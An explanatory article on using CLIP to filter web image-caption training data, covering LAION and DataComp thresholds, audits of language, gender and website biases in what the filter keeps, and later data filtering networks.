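# Lessons from CLIP Filtering for Using AI Models to Curate Training Data

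## How CLIP filtering works, and three ways models curate data

CLIP filtering cleans large collections of captioned images from the web. A trained model called CLIP scores how well each caption fits its image, engineers discard the pairs that score too low, and a new model is trained on the rest. The model that filters the data is the curator, and the model trained on the filtered data is its successor. Builders of open image datasets adopted the method in 2021. Developers now use language models in much the same way, to select, grade and rewrite the text used to train other language models.

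### Why web captions needed filtering

The captions come from alt-text, a line of text that web authors attach to images in a page's code. Browsers can show it when an image fails to load, screen readers read it aloud to visitors with impaired sight, and search engines use it to index the page (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). To someone building a dataset, alt-text looks like free labels for billions of pictures.

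Alt-text is often missing or uninformative. WebAIM (2025), a web-accessibility organisation, checked the home pages of the million most popular sites and found that 18.5% of images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 13.4% used a word like "image" or "blank", a file name, or a copy of neighbouring text. Together, these two groups make up nearly a third of all the images. Popular home pages are only a rough guide to the wider web that dataset builders crawl. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?* that site owners also write alt-text to climb search rankings. A string of keywords written for that purpose may not describe the picture well.

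Simple rules catch the worst of this. LAION-5B excludes any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. But rules like these can't catch a fluent caption attached to the wrong picture. That requires comparing the caption with the picture, which people can't do by hand for billions of pairs.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures and text

OpenAI built CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) in early 2021. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be treated as a vector, or arrow, in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

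Training starts from a batch of images with their real captions. Four pairs give sixteen combinations of image and caption, of which four match and twelve do not. The training procedure adjusts both networks so that matching arrows point in similar directions and non-matching arrows point apart. For image $i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, it pushes this fraction towards 1:

$$\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

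Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The procedure also runs in the other direction, comparing one caption with all the images. Nobody has to label the data, because the matching pairs come from the web and the other items in the batch serve as mismatches.

In training, CLIP learns to score an image's true caption higher than the other captions in the batch. Training doesn't set a score at which a caption counts as accurate, so anyone who uses CLIP as a filter has to choose one.

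CLIP's original training set held about 400 million image-text pairs. OpenAI collected them by searching for text that matched roughly 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI released the model but kept the data, so outsiders needed another source of pairs to train their own CLIP. OpenAI's *Model Card* describes the training data as skewed towards richer countries and towards younger, male internet users. It also advises using CLIP only in English, because OpenAI had neither deliberately trained nor evaluated it on any other language.

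### From a score to a decision

The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity of its two embeddings:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows, so only the angle between them affects the score. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

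Suppose a photograph of a red bicycle against a brick wall has the embedding (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and these numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Caption | Embedding | Length | Product with image | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red bicycle leaning against a brick wall" | (4, 7, −4) | 9 | 4 + 14 − 8 = 10 | 10/27 ≈ 0.37 |
| "our weekend" | (7, 4, −4) | 9 | 7 + 8 − 8 = 7 | 7/27 ≈ 0.26 |
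| "bicicleta roja apoyada en una pared de ladrillo" | (6, 2, −3) | 7 | 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 | 4/21 ≈ 0.19 |

A threshold of 0.3 keeps only the first caption. The second should be removed, but the third is a Spanish translation of the first and just as accurate. In this example, it scores lower than a caption that never mentions a bicycle. A text network that has learned mostly from English can place a good Spanish sentence in the wrong part of the space, and a threshold can't separate bad captions from ones the model misreads. A blind spot is a kind of data that a curator systematically misjudges.

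### Three thresholds

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, was the first to apply the method publicly at scale. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dropped every pair scoring below 0.3, which left 413 million. Their only explanation for the threshold is that it "was selected based on human inspections".

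For LAION-5B the following year, Schuhmann and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions. They scored captions in other languages with a separate multilingual CLIP and removed those below 0.26, which partly addresses the problem in the Spanish example. The filtering removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

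Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tested the choice of threshold experimentally in *DataComp*, a benchmark that fixes the training code and computing budget and lets participants vary only the data. Its candidate pool, meaning the data before the filter under study is applied, contains 12.8 billion pairs. The team had already screened the pool for sexual and toxic content, partly with a classifier that runs on CLIP embeddings, so CLIP had affected what was in the pool before anyone computed a CLIP score for filtering.

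They then trained models on subsets of different sizes. Random subsets did worse the smaller they got, while subsets chosen by CLIP score did best at an intermediate size, about the top 30% of the pool. At the largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool correctly classified 72.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without any training on that test. A model trained on the top 30% reached 76.4%, and the average over 38 tests rose from 0.621 to 0.650. Both models were trained on the same total number of examples, so training on the smaller set used each pair more than three times. Since random cuts only hurt performance, the gain must come from which pairs remained.

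The best released set, DataComp-1B, added a second condition. The team grouped images by their CLIP embeddings and kept only the groups nearest to ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 79.2%, as one would hope after selecting images that resemble ImageNet, but the average over all 38 tests also rose, to 0.663. LAION's older rule still beat both filters on retrieval tests, where a model must find the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image, so "best" here refers to the average over these 38 tests.

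Hong and colleagues describe all these thresholds as chosen to optimise downstream test results. That fits DataComp well, but less so LAION-400M, where the stated basis for the threshold was people looking at examples.

The thresholds are also not on the same scale. According to Hong and colleagues, DataComp's top 30% begins at 0.281 when a smaller version of CLIP does the scoring and at 0.243 when a larger version does. The caption "our weekend", with its score of 0.26, would fail both of LAION's English rules but would pass DataComp's if the larger model had produced that score. Under a top-30% rule, unlike a fixed threshold, whether a pair is kept also depends on what else is in the pool.

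### Selecting, scoring and rewriting

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every selection method into a utility function, which gives each item a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. In CLIP filtering, the utility function is the cosine and the selection mechanism is the threshold. The survey also separates methods that change how often an item appears in the dataset from methods that change the item itself. Models curate data in three ways that follow from these distinctions.

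Selection keeps some items in the training set and drops the rest, without changing the wording of those it keeps. LAION-400M is a clear example.

Scoring determines how much each item counts. The score stays in use after the first cut, for example to set how many times the successor is trained on a document, or the probability that a document is included at all. In one of the survey's examples, a page is included with a probability that depends on how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article. A page that looks nothing like Wikipedia then still has a small chance of inclusion, whereas a hard threshold would exclude it. Scoring and selecting overlap, since most selection begins with some kind of score.

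Rewriting changes the content of the items. For images, *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) reports experiments on DataComp's pool with captions written by a second model, BLIP2. Rewriting is now routine for text. The developers of the language model Kimi K2 rephrase their knowledge texts up to ten times, according to *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026). In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one small model to decide whether to drop each passage, leave it alone, prune it or send it for rewriting.

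When a model only selects data, all the text its successor trains on comes from the web, so any damage is caused by text that is missing or out of proportion. A model that rewrites data can also lose content, and it can add false details or habits of phrasing that did not come from any web author.

CLIP filtering judges each image-text pair on its own. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* distinguishes individual-level methods like this from group-level ones, which also consider how items relate to each other. A threshold on individual scores applies the same rule to the ten-millionth photograph of a sports car and the only photograph of a village festival, so the festival photograph is removed if it scores below the threshold.

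### Where in training the curator acts

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of language model training. It uses broad web-scale data, and most curation at this stage removes data. Albalak and colleagues put Common Crawl at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, and a filter at that scale has to use little compute per page.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes later and uses far less data. The model learns from example prompts and responses how to act as an assistant or do some narrower job. Another model, called the teacher, often writes the responses. Huang and colleagues trained the curator in DataOrchestra this way. They had a large teacher model draft plans for cleaning passages of web text, revised the plans after trying them out, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on about 300,000 of the results. A curator can therefore itself be a successor that has already picked up a teacher's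 habits.

An error in a pretraining filter skews the mix of data the model reads, while a bad SFT example directly shows the model a bad answer to imitate.

### Four questions for every case

When one model curates data for another, it helps to ask what standard the curator applied, what the process lost or passed on, who could have noticed these effects, and what could correct them.

The standard behind a model's score is often vaguer than a number makes it seem. *Recycling the Web* (2025) links the rise of model-based filtering to the difficulty of defining "quality". The model stands in for a definition nobody has written down. CLIP filtering kept images that resembled their text, as judged by one network trained on mostly English data. OpenAI had declared any deployed use of that network out of scope. Hong and colleagues argue that filtering the data for a deployed model is such a use.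 It's hard to disagree, since the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of LAION-5B.

To measure the loss of a kind of data, researchers count it before and after filtering and calculate its pass rate, the share that survives. To show that a successor model has inherited a trait from its curator, they have to train successors with and without that curator and compare them. Uneven pass rates are a reason to suspect harm in the trained model, but they don't measure that harm.

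Who can notice problems with a filtered dataset depends mostly on what its builders release. LAION's pipeline saved only the pairs above the threshold, so outsiders could inspect those but not the pairs it had removed. LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, although LAION had used CLIP embeddings to screen for illegal content. Gadre and colleagues published an index of their whole pool with the CLIP scores attached, which let Hong and colleagues compare the pairs the filter kept with those it removed. Commercial developers seldom release either their filtered data or an index of the full pool. Albalak and colleagues observe that knowledge of effective data selection is concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share their methods.

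How fully a curation mistake can be corrected depends on what data was kept. Anyone who has the candidate pool and its scores can change a filtering threshold in an afternoon. Without the pool, they can only give more weight to the examples that survived. Similarly, rewritten text can be restored only if someone kept the original. Web pools also shrink over time because they are stored as links, some of which stop working. When Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion images, they ended up with 16.8 billion pairs. Even after the dataset is repaired, any successor model already trained on the old version has to be retrained, and a training run at DataComp's largest scale took 81 hours on 512 GPUs.

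## What an audit found in a CLIP-filtered dataset

LAION released its first CLIP-filtered dataset in September 2021, and objections followed within weeks. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) complained of "data-incest", because LAION had used CLIP to choose the data for training more models like CLIP. CLIP's errors would therefore affect which captions later models were trained on.

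The auditors wrote their own captions for well-known photographs and scored them with CLIP. One photograph shows the American astronaut Eileen Collins in an orange suit, with a flag behind her. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so LAION's threshold of 0.3 would have kept only the second. For Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption describing a former president scored below 0.3, while one repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya scored above it.

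These examples show that a false or demeaning caption can outscore a fair one, but not how often that happens. They also don't isolate the effect of prejudice, because the housewife caption mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, both visible in the photograph, and the astronaut caption mentions neither. The extra detail may account for some of the difference in scores.

Birhane and colleagues also quoted OpenAI's model card for CLIP to criticize LAION's use of the model. In the card, OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users and expects them to study CLIP's abilities and biases. OpenAI advises against even undeployed uses, such as image search in a restricted setting, unless the user has first tested CLIP on that task with a fixed set of categories. Captions from the open web have no fixed set of categories, so LAION's use was far from what OpenAI intended.

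Schuhmann and colleagues conceded much of this in the LAION-5B paper a year later. They wrote that filtering with CLIP had also brought in its flaws and biases, and that the dataset might make those biases worse. They added that the bias "cannot be trivially assessed", because OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data. Without that data, the source of the bias is hard to trace. Its effects are easier to study, since anyone with a pool of image-text pairs and a copy of CLIP can run the filter and compare what goes in with what comes out.

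### How the audit worked

Hong and colleagues did this with the small version of DataComp's pool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They scored every pair with the larger CLIP model and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. Then they sorted pairs into groups and calculated each group's pass rate.

Image-caption pairs from the web don't record who is in the picture or who wrote the caption, so Hong and colleagues had to infer it. They searched the captions for words such as "woman", "Muslim" and "lesbian". They ran Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition, on 100,000 images and a language detector on 100,000 captions. They inferred geography from the country ending of the web address and the location of the server, and subject matter from a commercial classification of websites. Their samples were too small to analyse captions and images in combination, so they analysed them separately. The results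 therefore can't show, for instance, how often the filter keeps a picture of an older woman with a Turkish caption.

### What the filter rewards

Pass rates differed greatly by language. The detector identified 35.5% of the captions as English, and 48% of these passed the filter, compared with 30% of the whole pool, so about 20% of the remaining captions must have passed. English therefore rose from just over a third of the pool to about 57% of the filtered set. This is expected, since CLIP was trained mostly on English.

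Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates. Among languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, the more common ones tended to pass more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that the leading languages benefit from being similar to English. The language detector probably mislabelled some very short captions. It also assigned at least 1,000 of the 100,000 captions to Catalan, which seems suspiciously high for the web.

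Much of the geographical skew appears to reflect the language skew. Sites with non-Western country domains mostly had low pass rates. When the team looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates.

Hong and colleagues also argue that their language results cast doubt on LAION's multilingual dataset, which its builders offered as a resource for less-studied languages. This argument overreaches, because LAION scored non-English captions with a separate multilingual model, while the audit tested OpenAI's English-trained model on all captions. The multilingual model may well score some languages higher than others, but the audit didn't measure that.

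Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category of website, 20 percentage points above the next, although shops, image hosts and personal blogs supplied much more of the pool. This is probably because buyers find stock photos by searching, which gives sellers a strong incentive to describe exactly what each picture shows. Someone posting a family photograph on a blog can write "our weekend" and be understood. That caption may be just as honest, but it doesn't describe the picture in a way that CLIP can match.

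Many of the sites with the highest pass rates earn their income from the images themselves. The top twenty included stock-photo agencies and Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another. The filter raised the share of such material in the training data, though no one had decided that it should. Hong and colleagues suggest that this might matter in copyright cases, where plaintiffs argue that developers found their work especially valuable, but they leave that question to lawyers.

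Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions containing other identity words. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern in a text dataset that its builders had cleaned with a list of forbidden words. CLIP has no such list, and OpenAI didn't train it to detect offensive text. One possible explanation is that a photograph seldom shows anyone's sexual orientation. A filter for visual match will tend to give a lower score to a caption that mentions something the picture doesn't show, even if the caption is true.

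Captions that mention women passed at a rate of 61%, about twice the pool's average of 30%, so a low pass rate for one identity word doesn't mean that CLIP gives low scores to every caption about people. The English pass rate of 48% is a fairer baseline than the pool's average for most of the words on the team's list, because they are English.

### The arithmetic of exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues introduced the term "exclusion amplification" to describe filters that remove at a higher rate what was already scarce in the candidate pool. Their clearest example comes from faces. Rekognition found exactly one face in about 11,000 of the 100,000 images. Faces it labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The pass rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher for faces labelled male.

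These three figures are enough to recover the pass rates themselves. If $M$ and $F$ are the numbers of male-labelled and female-labelled images, and $p_M$ and $p_F$ are their pass rates, then the ratio after filtering is

$$\frac{M\,p_M}{F\,p_F}=\frac{M}{F}\times\frac{p_M}{p_F}$$

The male-to-female ratio was 1.421 before the filter and 1.639 after it, so the ratio of pass rates, $p_M/p_F$, is 1.639 / 1.421, or about 1.153. The male pass rate is therefore about 15.3% higher than the female rate. Since the difference is 3.8 percentage points, the female pass rate is about 3.8 / 0.153 = 24.8%, and the male rate is about 28.6%.

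| | Labelled male | Labelled female | Male per 100 female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | about 6,460 | about 4,540 | 142 |
| Pass rate | 28.6% | 24.8% | |
| After filtering | about 1,845 | about 1,125 | 164 |

A small difference in pass rates multiplies an imbalance that already exists, and another filter with the same preference would multiply it again. The change looks larger when described as a rise from 42.1% to 63.9% more male than female images than as a fall in the female share from 41.3% to 37.9%, though both describe the same images.

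The team checked the result with a second method. They used CLIP to embed portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which shows 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. They labelled each web face by the portraits nearest to it in the embedding space, leaving out faces whose nearest portraits differed in gender. The filter kept 608 of the 2,444 images labelled female (24.9%) and 847 of the 3,070 labelled male (27.6%). Male images outnumbered female images by 26% before filtering and by 39% after.

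This is limited confirmation because both methods used the same 11,000 images, and the second took its labels from the same kind of model that did the filtering. The 2.7-point gap is also only about 2.3 standard errors, compared with more than four for the Rekognition result. The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is less certain.

Which gender passed the filter more often depended on age. Among the youngest faces, images labelled female were more numerous and more likely to pass, and above the age of 20 this reversed. In both age ranges the larger group passed more often, which is still exclusion amplification, though it harms boys in the younger range and women in the older one.

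The results for race don't fit this pattern. By the second method, about two thirds of the faces in the pool fell into the white group. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate, followed by white, then Latino, then Black faces, so the filter slightly reduced the underrepresentation of Black and Latino faces. Exclusion amplification therefore isn't a general law of CLIP filtering, even if some of the paper's summary statements read that way. It needs to be checked separately for each attribute.

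### Why unsafe material gets through

An explicit caption matches an explicit image well, so there is no reason to expect the pair to get a low CLIP score. DataComp's earlier screening was meant to catch such pairs. The audit indicates roughly how much of this material the screening missed, and how much of that CLIP filtering then removed.

Hong and colleagues obtained website categories for about 400,000 pairs from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Of these, 4,104 came from sites in categories such as pornography, violence or extremism. The CLIP filter passed 1,038 of them, or 25%, not far below the 30% pass rate for the whole pool. Because a pornographic site can hold harmless pictures, the team also read the captions. They judged 211 to be sexually explicit, and 11 of those pairs passed the filter.

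Those 11 are only 5% of the explicit captions, so the filter removed most of them. This was unintended, and may have happened because such captions tend to advertise more than they describe the image. It might not happen again with another pool or another version of CLIP.

Scaling the counts up to DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion pairs gives about 130 million pairs from such websites, of which about 33 million would pass the CLIP filter. For explicit captions, the estimates are about 6.8 million in the pool and 350,000 after filtering. The last figure is very rough because it is based on 11 cases. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 250,000 to 450,000, but that is only about one standard error on either side. A proper 95% interval would run from roughly 180,000 to 630,000. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because they read only English captions from the listed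 sites and didn't examine the images.

LAION also tried to use CLIP to spot unsafe images, and attached a warning label to each pair in LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues searched the captions for "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, and found 34,516 matches. In 11,782 of these pairs, about a third, the caption or web address contained a word from a short list that included "porn" and "sex". LAION had labeled 164 of those pairs as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe. Some of the pairs were surely harmless, since the list also included "hot" and "adult", but it is unlikely that all 9,327 were.

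### What the pass rates leave open

Hong and colleagues note that they measured *imputed* groups, meaning the labels that software assigned. The software, Rekognition, infers gender from appearance and offers only two options. Random labelling errors would make a real gap look smaller, but errors that depend on the picture could create a false gap, for instance if the software tended to label blurred faces female and CLIP also gave blurred pictures low scores.

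Some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt-text, a possibility that Hong and colleagues acknowledge but say they could not check across millions of pairs. Even a perfect judge of captions would produce unequal pass rates if some groups' captions were less accurate than others'. Testing whether CLIP wrongly rejects some groups' captions would require checking a sample of the discarded pairs to see how many had accurate captions. CLIP's training gives an independent reason to expect mistakes on non-English text, but for the gap between male and female faces, the pass rates alone can't separate CLIP's errors from differences in how people write captions.

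Hong and colleagues also audited only the dataset and trained no models on it, so their statement that the filter may harm later models is a prediction. Two later studies provide more direct evidence about models, but neither isolates the effect of CLIP filtering.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in 107 million of the dataset's images, then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions contained particular kinds of words. A simple linear fit to those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias measured in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION data. This is good evidence that a dataset's make-up affects the models trained on it, but the audit can't show how much the filter contributed, because LAION kept no record of the pairs it rejected.

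In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They tested whether each model placed one group closer than another to pleasant words and images. The choice of training dataset predicted the results, while the model's design and size made no significant difference. They conclude that models trained on datasets filtered for performance tend to be more biased.

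The figures are less informative about CLIP filtering in particular. The analysis compared each family of datasets with CC12M, whose builders had replaced people's names with a generic word. On that scale, LAION's datasets scored 0.33, DataComp's scored 0.36, and OpenAI's original training data, which no earlier CLIP can have filtered, scored 0.35. The analysis also pooled tests on race, gender and age with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than it does insects, or musical instruments more strongly than weapons. A strong result on those last two is a sign that a model has learned ordinary associations well, and the better-performing models did have stronger ones.

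### The case for CLIP filtering, and its price

The main argument for CLIP filtering is that it works and a small organisation can afford it. According to Birhane and colleagues, LAION told donors in 2021 that every $5,000 would add at least a billion image-text pairs. Human reviewers could not check that many pairs for anything close to that price.

The resulting models were nearly as accurate as OpenAI's. Schuhmann and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on LAION-400M that classified 62.9% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size. For a larger model the figures were 72.8% and 75.6%, and training on two billion English pairs from LAION-5B raised LAION's result to 75.2%. These comparisons are between different datasets, so they don't isolate the filter's effect. The evidence that the filter itself helps comes from DataComp, where training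 on the top 30% of the pool gave better results than training on all of it.

Hong and colleagues don't dispute these results, but they object that "performance" means scores on a chosen set of tests, mostly of object recognition, and that nobody has justified the choice. ImageNet's pictures come largely from a few Western countries, so a filter that favours Western data could raise a model's ImageNet score while making the model worse for most of the world.

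In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found this kind of trade-off in trained models. They compared three versions of a large web dataset: pairs with English captions only, pairs in all languages, and those multilingual pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. On each version, they trained three models of a type closely related to CLIP, using ten billion examples per model.

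| Accuracy on | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

Keeping only English captions gave the best score on ImageNet and the worst on the other two tests. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. On the household objects, it was 32.5 percentage points more accurate for the richest homes than for the poorest, and training on the translated data cut that gap to 27.4 points. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have chosen the English-only data and missed these problems.

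This experiment tested a language filter, so extending its result to CLIP filtering is an inference. The English-only models saw no non-English captions, whereas about 43% of the captions that pass the CLIP filter are not in English, by the audit's figures. CLIP filtering also removes bad captions, which a language filter isn't designed to do. CLIP filtering likely has a similar effect on successor models, but probably a weaker one. A direct test would require training models on CLIP-filtered and unfiltered data and testing them on pictures from around the world.

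Pouget and colleagues also found that models trained first on the worldwide data and then briefly on English captions could match the English-only models on the Western tests while still outperforming them on the international ones.

Hong and colleagues recommend that developers stop using CLIP to filter new training datasets. They say developers should explain what they mean by good data, and why, when they choose a replacement, and test it for bias before relying on it. They also recommend that dataset builders publish enough for outsiders to repeat this kind of audit, under licences that restrict misuse. They don't know how to build a fairer filter and leave that to later work, some of which keeps CLIP and reweights the image-text pairs that pass the filter.

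For unsafe material, the auditors recommend several safeguards rather than one, including a way for people to have images taken down and for developers to update the models trained on them. Their easiest suggestion is to drop every image-text pair from a website that Cloudflare classes as unsafe. This would have removed all 1,038 pairs from such sites that passed the filter in their sample, but it would miss explicit pictures on ordinary sites.

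## Why a better model is not always a better filter

By 2023, open models had overtaken OpenAI's original CLIP on ImageNet. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024) tested whether one of them could replace it as a filter. They found that a model's ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to how well it filtered training data. Their best filter was a small CLIP model trained on unusually clean captions.

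### Judging a filter by the model it produces

Fang and colleagues train a filter, use it to cut down a fixed pool of image-caption pairs, and train a new model from scratch on what remains. They grade the filter by the new model's test scores, not by the filter's own. The pool, training code and computing budget come from DataComp. Most of the comparisons use a pool of 128 million pairs and a small training budget, which keeps all the scores low. A model trained on the whole pool reaches 17.6% on ImageNet.

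Fang and colleagues tested CLIP models trained on seven different datasets and found no correlation between a filter's ImageNet accuracy and that of the model trained on the data it selected. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's CLIP despite having "30% less ImageNet performance". This probably means 30 percentage points, since the weakest filters in their plot scored about 45% and OpenAI's larger CLIP scores about 75%.

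Shechter and Carmon (2025) provide an independent check in *Filter Like You Test*, where they ran several filters on the same pool and kept the top 20% each time.

| Filter | Successor on ImageNet | Successor's average on 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small CLIP | 28.2% | 0.327 |
| OpenAI's larger CLIP | 26.7% | 0.317 |
| Small CLIP, trained further on 12 million cleaner pairs | 29.7% | 0.333 |
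| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two caption datasets | 34.2% | 0.348 |

OpenAI's larger CLIP is about 12 points more accurate on ImageNet than the small one, but the model trained on the data it selected did slightly worse on both measures than the model trained on the small one's selection. The difference could be partly luck, but there is no sign that the larger CLIP is the better filter.

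Classifying images and filtering training data require different skills. To score well on ImageNet, a model must tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. A filter seldom needs to make that distinction, but it must detect that the caption "free shipping on all orders" doesn't describe a photo of a terrier.

Some theory supports this view. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) analyses a simplified, linear version of CLIP's training. With $n$ pairs, of which a fraction $\eta$ are correctly matched, the error without filtering is proportional to the first expression below. A perfect filter would leave $\eta n$ pairs, all matched, and substituting these values into the same formula gives the second expression.

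$$\text{unfiltered: }\ \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{perfectly filtered: }\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta n}}$$

If a quarter of the pairs match, the error without filtering is four times that of an entirely clean pool of the same size. A perfect filter, which discards the other three quarters, halves the error to twice that of the clean pool. Pareek and colleagues prove that filtering with a trained model can also help, even though real filters make mistakes. In this simplified setting, a filter only needs to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones.

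Fang and colleagues also tried filters that checked only whether an image resembled those in a good dataset, and so couldn't catch wrong captions. A model trained on data chosen by the best of these filters scored 26.6% on ImageNet and 0.295 on average. With a CLIP filter trained on 12 million cleaner image-caption pairs, the scores were 28.9% and 0.335.

### A little bad data spoils a filter

How well a filter works might depend on the quality of its own training data rather than on how well it recognizes objects. To test this, Fang and colleagues started with 10 million image-caption pairs from CC12M, a public dataset with relatively clean captions. They replaced a growing share of these with raw pairs from the web, trained a filter on each mixture, and ran every filter on the same pool.

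The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually as the share of raw data in their training data grew, but even a small share sharply reduced their value as filters. The data they selected was then only slightly better than the unfiltered pool. Checking ImageNet accuracy would have revealed little wrong with the filters trained on a small share of raw data.

Fang and colleagues don't establish why this happens. A likely explanation is that CLIP's training treats every pair as a correct match. When a product photo in the raw web data has the caption "free shipping", training pushes the embeddings of the photo and caption together, and the filter later gives similar pairs a high score. The filter still learns what a terrier looks like from the good pairs in the mixture, so its image recognition suffers less than its filtering.

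The result comes from one small training set and one kind of contamination. It can't mean that any raw data ruins a filter, because CLIP is a useful filter and OpenAI also collected its training data from the web, though through targeted searches. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports that a model can learn from a noisy pool while repeatedly filtering it, and end up choosing data about as useful as the data OpenAI's CLIP chooses. The best filters now do better than CLIP, but this finding suggests that how a filter learns from bad data matters as well as how much of it there is.

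### What 357 million checked captions bought

Fang and colleagues built their best filter by further training OpenAI's small CLIP on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. They then fine-tuned it briefly on ImageNet and on two sets of captioned photographs, MS COCO and Flickr30k. They used the filter to keep the top 15% of DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, which produced a dataset called DFN-2B.

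A model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the same kind of model trained on DataComp-1B. Fang and colleagues report results for the filter without its final fine-tuning, which show where the improvement came from.

| Successor's score on | DataComp-1B | DFN, no fine-tuning | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.2% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Variants of ImageNet | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.688 |
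| A varied set of vision tasks | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.656 |
| Retrieval | 0.608 | 0.631 | 0.649 |
| All 38 tests | 0.663 | 0.666 | 0.669 |

Before the new filter was fine-tuned, the data it selected gave slightly worse ImageNet results than DataComp-1B, so the 2.2-point win depends on fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet. DataComp's builders had also used ImageNet's training images to choose their data, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. The gain across all 38 tests is much smaller. Retrieval improved most, and more than half of that improvement was present before fine-tuning.

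The verified captions helped more when used to train the filter than when added to the successor's training data. People had checked a few hundred million captions, and the filter applied their standard to billions more. When Fang and colleagues added all 357 million pairs directly to a dataset filtered by OpenAI's CLIP, the resulting model reached 77.4% on ImageNet and an average of 0.654. Using the same captions to train the filter gave 78.7% and 0.666, even without fine-tuning. Adding the captions to DFN-2B as well made almost no difference.

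Those captions belong to Apple, where most of the team worked, and are not public. A filter trained on about 30 million publicly available pairs still beat OpenAI's CLIP at all three pool sizes tested. With the largest pool, its successor reached 77.0% on ImageNet, against 76.4% for CLIP's, and averaged 0.658, against 0.638. Half of those 30 million pairs came from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate in Hong and colleagues' audit of CLIP filtering, and a filter trained on stock-photo captions may favour them even more. This can't be checked from Fang and colleagues' paper, which gives no pass rates by language, country or type of website.

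DFN-2B no longer holds the record for this kind of filtering. On the 128-million-pair pool, Shechter and Carmon later reached 40.1% on ImageNet using only public resources, compared with 37.1% for the original filter's successor. Developers still went on using data from the original filter. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) reports gains of up to 1.4% from replacing DataComp-1B with a larger dataset that Fang and colleagues had made with the filter used for DFN-2B.

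### Teaching a filter to the test

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their filter on ImageNet. Because ImageNet has labels rather than captions, they put each label into a stock phrase such as "a photo of a terrier". After this training, the filter gives higher scores to web pairs in which the picture clearly shows an ImageNet category and the caption names it. More of these pairs stay in the filtered dataset, so a model trained on it sees more examples of what ImageNet tests, without training on ImageNet itself.

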